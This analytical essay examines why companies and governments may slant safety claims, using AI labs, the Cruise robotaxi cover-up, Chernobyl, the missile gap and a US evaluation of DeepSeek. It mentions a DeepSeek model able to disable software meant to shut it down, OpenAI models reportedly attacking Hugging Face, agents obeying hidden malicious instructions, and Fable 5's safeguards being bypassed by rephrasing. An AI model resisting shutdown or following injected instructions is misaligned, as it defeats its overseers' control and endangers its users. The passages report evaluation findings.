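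The immediate cause of the June restrictions on Anthropic was a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reportedly got the model to reveal software flaws by rephrasing a question, and took their findings to the White House (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Officials had spent two months hearing how dangerous such models were, which may have made them quicker to act. But they also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), which suggests that they were worried about capability itself. They lifted the restrictions on Anthropic after less than three weeks.

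Anthropic stressed the danger in its April announcement, when it was choosing its own restrictions, and played it down in June, when the government imposed some. In its reply to the government, the company called the flaws that Fable had revealed minor and said rival models could find them too. Experts arguing Anthropic's case told the White House that Fable was "not uniquely good" at this work, an argument that Semafor thought put the company's moral high ground at risk. The April and June positions can both be true, because the warning concerned a model without the new safeguards and the reply concerned one way around them.

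The clearest sign that warnings themselves caused political trouble for a company came earlier, in 2025. After Anthropic described a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, a US senator called for tougher regulation. The Decoder reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had already accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was objecting to the warnings, not to a contract or a faulty safeguard. But Semafor found that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire.

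Public anger is harder to trace to warnings. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed a report in August that Anthropic's prospectus would tell investors about the backlash. Some of the anger has turned violent. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house a few days after someone fired 13 rounds at an Indianapolis councillor's home and left a note reading "no data centers". Talk of extinction may frighten people, but the Indianapolis note objected to data centers, so warnings cannot be the whole cause of the backlash.

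### Telling advertising from sincere concern

One test for a commercial motive is whether warnings become more frequent before a company raises money. Warnings and fundraising coincided in June 2026. Anthropic filed its draft prospectus a week after closing a $65 billion funding round, and in the same fortnight published a paper calling for a coordinated "slowdown or pause". OpenAI announced its own filing on the day its leaders proposed an international body with the power to slow AI development. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* argues that companies give up nothing by making such proposals, while their product launches and share sales show their real commitments.

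Such coincidences are bound to happen, however. Anthropic's fundraising and stock-market filings in 2026 fell mainly in February, late May to early June, and October. About 36 weeks of the year lie within six weeks of one of these dates, so a warning on a randomly chosen day would have roughly a 70% chance of falling that close to one. A useful study would have to count warnings over several years, include companies that seldom warn, and allow for new models, which prompt both warnings and investment, but no such study appears to exist.

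Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of existential risk increases investment and found none. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success both attracted money and made people worry. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but their point about cause and effect is sound. An experiment could test it by showing investors the same evidence of a model's ability, with and without a warning, and asking what they would pay.

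Outside tests can establish whether a warning is true, but a true warning may still be good advertising. Lost revenue is better evidence of motive. Amodei has written that there are products Anthropic will not build "even if they would make money", but nobody can check this unless the company names the products and says what they would have earned. Withholding a model costs little if the developer lacks the chips to serve more customers or plans to release it two months later. If a developer kept a finished, safeguarded model off the market for a year while rivals sold similar ones, publicity would be a much less plausible explanation.

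## Keeping the trust of customers and the public

A warning that a product might become dangerous can attract buyers, but news that it has hurt someone usually drives them away. After an accident, a company therefore has a reason to describe the harm as smaller, rarer or more clearly someone else's fault than its evidence suggests. Business customers can counter this incentive, because they lose money when a product fails and will pay more for a reliable one.

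### How much one accident tells customers

Passengers cannot judge how safe a driverless taxi is, even after a hundred smooth trips, because serious accidents are rare in fairly dangerous cars too. A serious accident changes people's view of the whole fleet because every car runs the same software, whereas a human driver's crash mostly affects their view of that driver.

Suppose people think a fleet is 90% likely to be safe, with one serious accident per 100 million miles, and 10% likely to be dangerous, with one per 5 million. If the fleet then has a serious accident in its first 5 million miles, they should raise their estimate that it is dangerous from 10% to 59%, because this would happen to about 63% of dangerous fleets and 5% of safe ones. If the company persuades them that any car would have had the same accident, the estimate stays at 10%. Regulators can reason the same way, and they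 can take every car off the road at once.

Hiding the harm saves the company money only if it is unlikely to be exposed. If an admission would cost $100 million and exposure would cost $1 billion, silence costs less on average only when the chance of exposure is below 10%. Executives worried about immediate press coverage may stay silent even when the chance is much higher.

### Why business buyers pay for safety

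*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies. An agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agency's reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training data, and each additional batch prevents fewer accidents than the last.

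In a simple version, an agency chooses the amount of safety data, x, that minimises Ab/x + λx. The first term is the cost of accidents and the second is the cost of the data. b measures how expensive accidents are, A measures how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs, and λ is the price of data. The total is lowest where Ab/x² = λ, so x = √(Ab/λ).

Competition makes A larger, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. With five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), A is 2.3 times as large as it would be if they maximised their joint profit. They therefore use about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

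The developer has a weaker incentive because, in the model, it pays nothing for accidents and gains from safety only by charging higher fees, which it negotiates with each agency. If it has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, and its general-purpose data suits the agencies' work only moderately well, it collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to collect more, but each one bargains separately.

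Tsoy's result is theoretical, not a finding about real companies, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that accidents always hurt the agency. But buyers reward safety only to the extent that they find out about failures, so if half of all accidents never came to light, b would halve and the agencies would use 29% less safety data.

### The Cruise accident, hour by hour

The fullest account of the Cruise taxi's accident in San Francisco comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), hired to investigate. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, and Cruise (2024) published their report.

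On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car's software misread the impact as a collision from the side and started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The Nissan's driver fled.

The first news reports blamed Cruise and did not mention the Nissan. Within minutes, Cruise had a video that proved them wrong, and its executives, who felt "under siege", concentrated on correcting the story. At 12:16 a.m. the communications staff drafted a note telling reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. The investigators found that the staff did not yet know the car had dragged her, so the statement was an honest error at that point.

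At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted in a chat channel with 77 colleagues that the car had moved again after the impact. At 6 a.m. staff discussed the dragging on a call that more than 100 people joined. Senior leaders then considered correcting the public statement but decided against it because, as one participant recalled, "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement".

Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon, although senior members of the communications team knew by then that it was false. They also showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging. When a Forbes reporter asked on October 5 whether the car had dragged the woman, Cruise did not answer, partly to avoid more bad headlines. It stopped using the false line only on October 13, after a company lawyer wrote, "I don't think we can say this."

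### What regulators learned

Cruise gave different audiences different parts of the story.

| Audience | What Cruise provided on October 3 | When Cruise disclosed the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | Shortened video and the "complete stop" line | Blog post on October 24 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Video call with a faulty connection; written report without the dragging | Full video that afternoon; in writing only in its 30-day report |
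| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Video call, probably with a faulty connection | Full video ten days later |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Phone call that did not mention the dragging | Full video on October 19 |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | Full video, played several times | The same day, when they asked |

Cruise's staff planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. Notes from their preparation for the NHTSA call describe the car's second movement as the "Biggest issue candidly", yet nobody raised it on the call. Officials who had watched a frozen screen had no reason to ask about the movement, but the San Francisco officials saw the whole video and asked about it straight away. A Cruise employee who was also seeing it for the first time compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning".

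Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours, so it could hardly expect to hide from one agency what it had shown to others. But the law firm was working for the companies it was investigating, and it did not interview the regulators.

Federal prosecutors reached a harsher result in November 2024. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge concerned the written report, which was supposed to describe what happened after the crash. Cruise had left the drafting to a paralegal, who told Quinn Emanuel he had not known about the dragging. Neither account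 of Cruise's intentions is neutral, because a law firm may be reluctant to accuse its client and a company may admit to a charge to avoid a trial.

### The penalties and the end of Cruise

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers. It found that the cars posed an unreasonable risk to the public and accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, recalled 950 cars and later cut 24% of its staff. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.

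Cruise's three fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million, or 0.007% of its $30 billion valuation in 2021. The utilities commission imposed its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) adds that Cruise had proposed $75,000 and that it paid the injured woman $8 million. Cruise also agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* and $500,000 to settle the criminal charge.

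Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run the business that justified that valuation. In December 2024 GM announced that it would concentrate on self-driving technology for personal cars, and NHTSA later closed its investigation, noting that Cruise had "ceased business operations". GM attributed its decision to the cost of expanding a taxi service and growing competition, so the accident may only have hastened Cruise's closure. Cruise might also have lost its permit for a time even if it had been completely candid, since the dragging was itself a serious safety failure.

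### "Level 4" and "fully driverless" in court

GM's shareholders argued in their lawsuit that "Level 4" and "fully driverless" meant the same thing, but Judge Shalina Kumar treated the phrases differently in March 2025. Her opinion in *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, available on FindLaw, shows that she could test both claims against the facts the shareholders alleged.

The judge took "fully driverless" to mean only that the cars ran without a safety driver, which they did. The investors alleged that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle and that staff stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles, but Cruise had disclosed that it used remote helpers. Passengers who had never read its safety report might have understood the phrase differently, but the court considered only what a reasonable investor would think.

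The engineering standard that defines "Level 4" requires a system to do all the driving itself within the conditions it was designed for, and to bring the car to a safe stop if it cannot continue. According to the investors, remote staff directed the cars 2% to 4% of the time, and cars often stalled in traffic. If that is true, the cars did not meet the standard, so this claim could proceed against Cruise, Vogt and Cruise's former chief operating officer.

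The judge also let the claims over the accident proceed against Cruise and Vogt, giving weight to evidence that Vogt had insisted on approving every video and statement. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reports that GM and its executives left the case in February 2026 because they had not made the remaining disputed statements. By June the investors were asking to sue as a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al*. No court has yet decided whether the investors' allegations are true.

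Wording also helped decide other cases. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, describe a suit against the software company GitLab that failed partly because GitLab's executives had said "we believe" and "we think". A suit against Tesla failed partly because Elon Musk had said only that people drove more safely with the system's help, not that it drove better than they did. The three lawyers expect companies to choose vaguer descriptions, an outcome the lawyers call "unfortunate".

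### When to believe a company's own safety figures

GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had said that Cruise's technology was already safer than a human driver. Judge Kumar dismissed the investors' claims about such statements because they had given no figures for human drivers to compare with Cruise's. Her ruling did not establish that the statements were true, only that the investors had not given her enough to call them false.

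Cruise had also driven too few miles to show whether its cars had a lower death rate than human drivers. Americans suffer roughly 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was lower, and Cruise had driven about 5 million. Injuries are more common, so a company can produce useful evidence about them sooner.

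The choice of what to count can change how serious a risk seems. NHTSA's review of Cruise covered 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five were collisions and three caused injuries. In its recall, Cruise called crashes like the one in October "extremely rare" and estimated that one could happen every 10 million to 100 million miles. The court's opinion restates this estimate as 82 to 820 crashes a day, which would be right only if Cruise's cars did nearly all the driving in the United States.

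Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the places where it operates. It counts crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, among other outcomes. Its own researchers do the analysis and choose the human benchmark, a choice that affects the result because many minor crashes are never reported to the police. But Waymo also publishes data that outsiders can match to the crash reports it must file with NHTSA. It could still choose a flattering comparison, but outsiders would probably notice if it left out a serious crash.

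Mandatory reports are a good check only if they are complete. After the October accident, Cruise reviewed its earlier reports to NHTSA and had to add missing details to four of them. A company's safety figures deserve more trust when an outsider has defined what counts as a crash and can compare the reports with police records or video.

### What chatbot developers say about harm

A chatbot can harm a user in a private conversation, and the developer usually holds the fullest record of it. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. On the day of the lawsuit, it publicly acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The admission was useful, but people in distress had already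 been relying on those safeguards.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations 65% to 80% less often. The company deserves credit for publishing such an uncomfortable number. But OpenAI itself defined the categories and measured the improvement, and outsiders had no equivalent of NHTSA's crash reports to compare with its figures.

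Regulators have started asking for such records. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered several providers of companion chatbots to explain what they had told users and parents about their products' intended audiences and negative effects, according to Pao and colleagues. The agency can make these demands without alleging that a company broke the law. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both state laws mainly target catastrophes, so they will reveal little about harm to individual users.

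### Whether admitting a fault lowers trust

Cruise's leaders thought a correction would damage their credibility. Experiments on crisis communication suggest that withholding one would damage it more, at least if the truth was going to come out. The communication researchers Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found in 2005 that people considered an organisation more credible when it disclosed a problem itself than when someone else disclosed it first. People who found the organisation more credible also thought the problem less serious.

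Similar evidence comes from medicine. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that period, so candour may not explain the whole drop. A decision not to sue is also an imperfect measure of trust.

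The 2005 experiment compared owning up with being exposed by someone else. A company tempted to stay silent hopes that nobody will find out, and if nobody does, silence could well harm it less than owning up. Cruise could no longer hope for that after the afternoon of October 3, when city officials watched the full video and asked why the car had moved again.

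## National prestige and what governments say

A government can maintain a misleading account for longer than Cruise could, because it can classify the evidence and has no permit that a regulator could suspend. It also speaks for a whole country's industry, which gives it reasons a single company lacks to slant its claims.

### Which way each motive pushes

Governments want their country to appear ahead of its rivals, partly out of pride and partly because allies, investors and engineers prefer to join a leader. They also protect industries that growth depends on. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that investment in data centers has sped up the US economy and boosted the stock market. A president who frightened investors might therefore slow growth. Officials who want money for a new programme may instead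 overstate a rival's strength, since legislators will often spend more to catch up than to stay ahead.

| Motive | Own capability | Own risks | Rival's capability | Rival's risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead of rivals | Overstate | Understate | Understate | Overstate |
| Protecting an industry | Usually overstate | Understate | Understate, if customers might switch | Overstate, for the same reason |
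| Justifying spending | Understate | Understate, if safety rules would slow the work | Overstate | Overstate |

Governments play down a rival's AI capability when they want prestige and exaggerate it when they want money, so their claims about rivals are the most useful for telling the two motives apart. Officials can also do both, telling voters that their country leads and legislators that it is about to fall behind.

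### What Chernobyl's operators did not know

The reactors at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine had a flaw that could make an emergency shutdown raise the power instead of cutting it. Operators controlled these reactors, known as RBMKs, with rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the nuclear reaction going. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with water beneath it. Lowering the rod again replaced that water with graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up until the absorbing part arrived. This was very dangerous when nearly all the rods were out, though it hardly mattered when only a few were.

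Operators normally kept the equivalent of 28 to 32 control rods in the core, needed the chief engineer's permission to go below 26, and had to shut the reactor down below 15. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff thought these limits were meant to help them control how power was distributed through the core. The RBMK documentation contained no mention that, with too few rods in the core, the emergency shutdown system would raise the reactor's power instead of reducing it. On the night of the accident in April 1986, the core held the equivalent of about eight rods.

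The designers had known of the effect since 1983, when start-up tests revealed it at Chernobyl and at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants that he intended to restrict the full withdrawal of rods, but he never imposed the restriction, according to INSAG-7, a 1992 report by an expert group at the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. Apparently people thought the dangerous conditions would not arise. This looks at least as much like neglect as concealment. In the report's foreword, the agency's director general blamed poor communication between designers, operators and regulators.

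There is stronger evidence that Soviet officials shaded the truth in what they told foreigners afterwards. In Vienna in August 1986, the Soviet chemist Valery Legasov maintained that only flagrant violations by the operators could have turned the reactor design's drawbacks into a disaster, and the IAEA's first report adopted this view. The Soviet delegation admitted some design faults. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes" lists the planned repairs, including longer control rods and more of them. But the delegation did not explain that the existing rods could speed up the reaction, although Soviet engineers had known this for three years.

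RBMK reactors supplied about half of the Soviet Union's nuclear electricity, so blaming the operators for the Chernobyl accident protected an industry as well as the country's reputation. INSAG-7 shifted the emphasis from the operators to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems.

### The missile gap

Around 1960, US politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was building far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Their figures came from National Intelligence Estimates, the US intelligence agencies' joint assessments.

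| Date | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| Estimate of August 1958 | Could reach 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| Estimate of June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in place |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later count, for 1961 | 4 launchers at the only operational base |

The 1958 forecast was therefore more than 100 times too high. It helped John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign, because he could accuse the Eisenhower administration of letting the country fall behind. It also helped the US Air Force, which would operate most of the missiles built in response. The Air Force's estimates were usually the highest of any service, while those of the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, tended to be the lowest.

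The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, helped his American opponents by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He wanted the Soviet Union to appear to be ahead and they wanted a bigger budget, so both exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles. President Eisenhower doubted their figures, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he could not publish the photographs without revealing secret flights over Soviet territory.

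The estimates of Soviet missile numbers kept falling, but the errors had a common cause, so the run of downward corrections is weak evidence of bias. In 1958 analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build, and readers took this as a forecast of how many they would build. Analysts corrected the figure once satellites had photographed enough of the country. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the White House promptly denied that it had reached this conclusion. The denial is better evidence of shading than the estimates are. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 missiles of a single type, the Minuteman.

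### President Trump's statements on AI risk

President Trump changed his tone on AI several times in the autumn of 2026, which lets us compare his statements with events at the time. On September 14 he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Ten days later, before talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

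On September 29 Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would set up internal controls and hire outside auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump had also told government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The new name is itself a claim about capability, because researchers normally reserve that term for systems far beyond human ability.

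On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its first stated purpose was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026).

Trump then softened his position. In a CBS interview broadcast on November 8, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). On November 19, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". In the same speech, he opposed "any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Within a day, News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety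 rules* (2026) reported that he was seeking cooperation with Xi on a subject he had wanted to leave alone in September.

New evidence about AI does not explain these changes well. The worst incident that ABC News mentions, an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, happened in July, two months before Trump called the danger a hoax. He cited no new finding when he softened his position. He may have received private briefings, which the government had the means to produce. It finalised a framework for testing advanced models in August, but Wang (2026) found in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had disclosed neither the framework document nor the tests.

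The share-price explanation fits September better than November. Stocks slipped on the morning of the "hoax" posts because investors feared that companies would build data centers more slowly. But if share prices had been his main concern, he would probably not have become more open to guardrails in November, when prices were falling.

Trump brought up rivalry with China in nearly everything he said about AI. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) lists it among the reasons AI appeals to him, along with a booming stock market and his place in history. The rivalry can explain why he kept opposing strict rules, but not why his tone changed, since it was a motive throughout.

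The timing suggests that the midterm elections influenced the change. Five days before the interview was broadcast, Republicans had lost more than 40 seats in the House and at least seven in the Senate, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026). Trump told CBS he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also linked the change to the elections in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, noting that many Americans opposed new data centers and wanted stronger rules. The change may be smaller than it looked, because someone can accept mild guardrails and still oppose "robust" regulation.

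Two of Trump's statements went further than the facts allowed. He called the dangers of AI a hoax, yet on the same day he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and his government had restricted Anthropic's models in June on national security grounds. His post dismissed "all other things bad" too, so it covered hacking as well as extinction. He also told CBS that China had no restrictions like those under discussion, but China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment since 2023. Neither statement shows what he privately believed, but the one about China made any American rule look like an advantage for a rival.

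### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

Governments should find it harder to slant official tests than speeches. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. According to GovConExec, it compared three DeepSeek models with four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers, so the results did not depend on the company's website.

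CAISI concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* put it. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives the main figures:

- Agents running on one DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as US ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their material.
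- DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the US models.
- One US model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.
- DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, who develops open models, replied in a blog post, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, that the evaluation was a political attack presented as science. He pointed out that CAISI had found no spyware or back door, and that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers send no data to China.

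Hartford is right about spyware, but that does not refute the security results, because an agent that obeys a stranger's instructions is dangerous wherever it runs. CAISI also included gpt-oss, another open-weight model, so it was not simply comparing open models with closed ones. A fairer criticism is that businesses often add their own filters to an open model, and a test of the bare model leaves these out.

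The political framing is easier to criticise than the measurements. The government's AI Action Plan had called for assessing foreign AI and securing American leadership, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, so officials had chosen the target before anyone ran a test. The narrative test was also one-sided, because it didn't count how often each model repeated false statements by the US government. But anyone with enough computing power can check the test scores, because DeepSeek's models are free to download.

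Fourteen months later, US legislators described Chinese models as stronger than CAISI had. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed the models' spread partly to "near-frontier performance" and found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and quality customers wanted. Its first set of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". Chinese models had improved in the meantime, so both assessments may have been right when they were published. Each also suited its purpose, since CAISI's results discouraged Americans from using DeepSeek and the committee's findings supported spending on a competitor. The committee also argued that much of China's apparent progress came from copying American models, which allowed the committee to present China as a serious threat without giving it much credit.

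### Chinese claims by the same standard

China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, announced the results of its own test in the same month as CAISI. Several hundred security researchers attacked 15 models and applications from Chinese companies and found 281 flaws, 177 of them specific to language models. A government interested only in prestige would not have published these results. But CNCERT announced totals instead of full results for each product, so outsiders could not repeat the test or compare the companies. CAISI was more open by that standard, although it could more easily be frank about a foreign company.

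Chinese officials and state media also make broad claims about safety. Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Xiao told Global Times that China had built a fairly complete system of AI regulation, with special rules for agents and humanlike chatbots. The rules are public, but they do not prove that products are safe. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that DeepSeek's latest model had better safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

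Those tests came from a Chinese AI safety group. They covered a newer model and different dangers, so they do not confirm CAISI's figures, but they make it harder to dismiss every bad result for DeepSeek as a product of American rivalry.

### What makes an official evaluator independent

Published methods let researchers in a rival country repeat a test and dispute it, but developers can train their models on published questions. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), NIST's new testing platform uses data that developers have not seen. This prevents cheating but also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. An evaluator could publish its procedure and some sample questions, and let a foreign institute inspect the rest in confidence.

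Joint testing helps most when the partners want different results. NIST records that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have worked together, and an international network of evaluators has published shared practices for measurement. If British testers reproduce an American result, a simple error becomes less likely. But China was not a founding member of the network, and allies may share an interest in making Chinese models look bad. A result signed by both American and Chinese evaluators would be much more convincing.

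The terms of a test can protect its findings from the influence of the company whose model is being tested. DeepSeek paid the Chinese organisation Concordia AI to test a model released in August 2026. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings, and the fee was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome. A government evaluator needs similar protection from its own ministers, including the right to publish before they comment.

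An evaluator also needs some distance from the industry. CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American business, and its founding instructions in 2025 included guarding US technology against burdensome foreign regulation. It has also relied on Scale AI for a test of chemical risks, which the company published in October (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses the centre's newer initials). Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A company with such ties may have the best experts available, but the evaluator should disclose the ties and have someone else check the test questions.

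Until 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear reactors and judged their safety. Congress then abolished it and gave the safety work to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress could likewise move CAISI out of the Commerce Department, and it could give CAISI's director a fixed term so that the director would not lose the job over an unwelcome result.

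## Reassurance during a panic: central banks and the encryption warnings of 2026

Even officials who, unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, have no industry to promote can have a reason to understate a danger, because fear sometimes does more harm than the danger itself. Central bankers have the longest experience of this problem. US security officials faced a version of it in December 2026, when they had to tell the public that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

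### How fear can ruin a sound bank

In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained how a run can destroy a bank that has made no bad loans. The bank lets depositors withdraw their money at any time but lends most of it for years. If it needs the money back early, it has to sell the loans at a loss.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $1,000 in a bank. The bank keeps $20,000 in cash and lends $80,000, and the borrowers will repay $88,000 in a year. If the bank sold the loans today, it would get only $40,000. Each depositor can take out $1,000 now or $1,050 in a year. If 20 people need their money now, the cash covers them, and the $88,000 covers the $84,000 the bank will owe the other 80.

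Now suppose a few more people withdraw because they are nervous. For every extra $1,000 they take, the bank has to sell $2,000 of loans. If six nervous people join the first 20, those who wait still get about $1,011 each. If seven do, those who wait get about $995, less than they could have had today. At that point everyone does better by withdrawing, even people who know the loans are good. The bank can raise only $60,000, so the first 60 people in the queue get their money and the other 40 get nothing.

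This gives officials a public-spirited reason to be less than fully truthful. Suppose a regulator learns that the borrowers will repay only $82,000. Patient depositors would then get $1,025 instead of $1,050, and would still gain by waiting. But if the regulator announces the shortfall, seven people may panic and withdraw early, costing the others far more than $25 each.

Diamond and Dybvig preferred deposit insurance as the remedy for bank runs. People who know that the government will repay them have no reason to run, so the government may never have to pay. Depositors may reasonably ignore an official who offers reassurance without such a guarantee.

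### What automatic reassurance costs

Suppose rumours surround 100 banks, of which 80 are sound. If officials vouch for all 100, depositors learn nothing and still think any given bank has an 80% chance of being sound. If officials refuse to vouch for half of the bad banks, depositors learn more from their support, because 80 of the 90 banks they vouch for, or 89%, are sound. But depositors will also know that the other ten are bad and will withdraw their money from them at once. Officials who cannot accept that outcome will vouch for every bank, and the public will eventually notice that they do.

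European officials damaged their credibility in this way in May 2011. *Der Spiegel* reported that euro-area finance ministers were about to hold a secret meeting on Greece. A spokesman for Jean-Claude Juncker, who chaired their group, falsely denied that any meeting was taking place. He later explained that he had followed instructions and that US markets were still open. Juncker had said that spring that "when it becomes serious, you have to lie". The denial may have kept investors calm for a few hours, but it gave them good reason to doubt later denials.

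### Vague statements and crowded-out judgment

Jeremy Stein offered an explanation for why central banks often speak vaguely in *Cheap Talk and the Fed* (1989). In his model, the Federal Reserve wants investors to know its plans but would gain a little today if they believed something slightly different. So, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, investors can trust a broad range but not an exact figure. An honest official may likewise have to say something loose, like "no immediate threat", to be believed.

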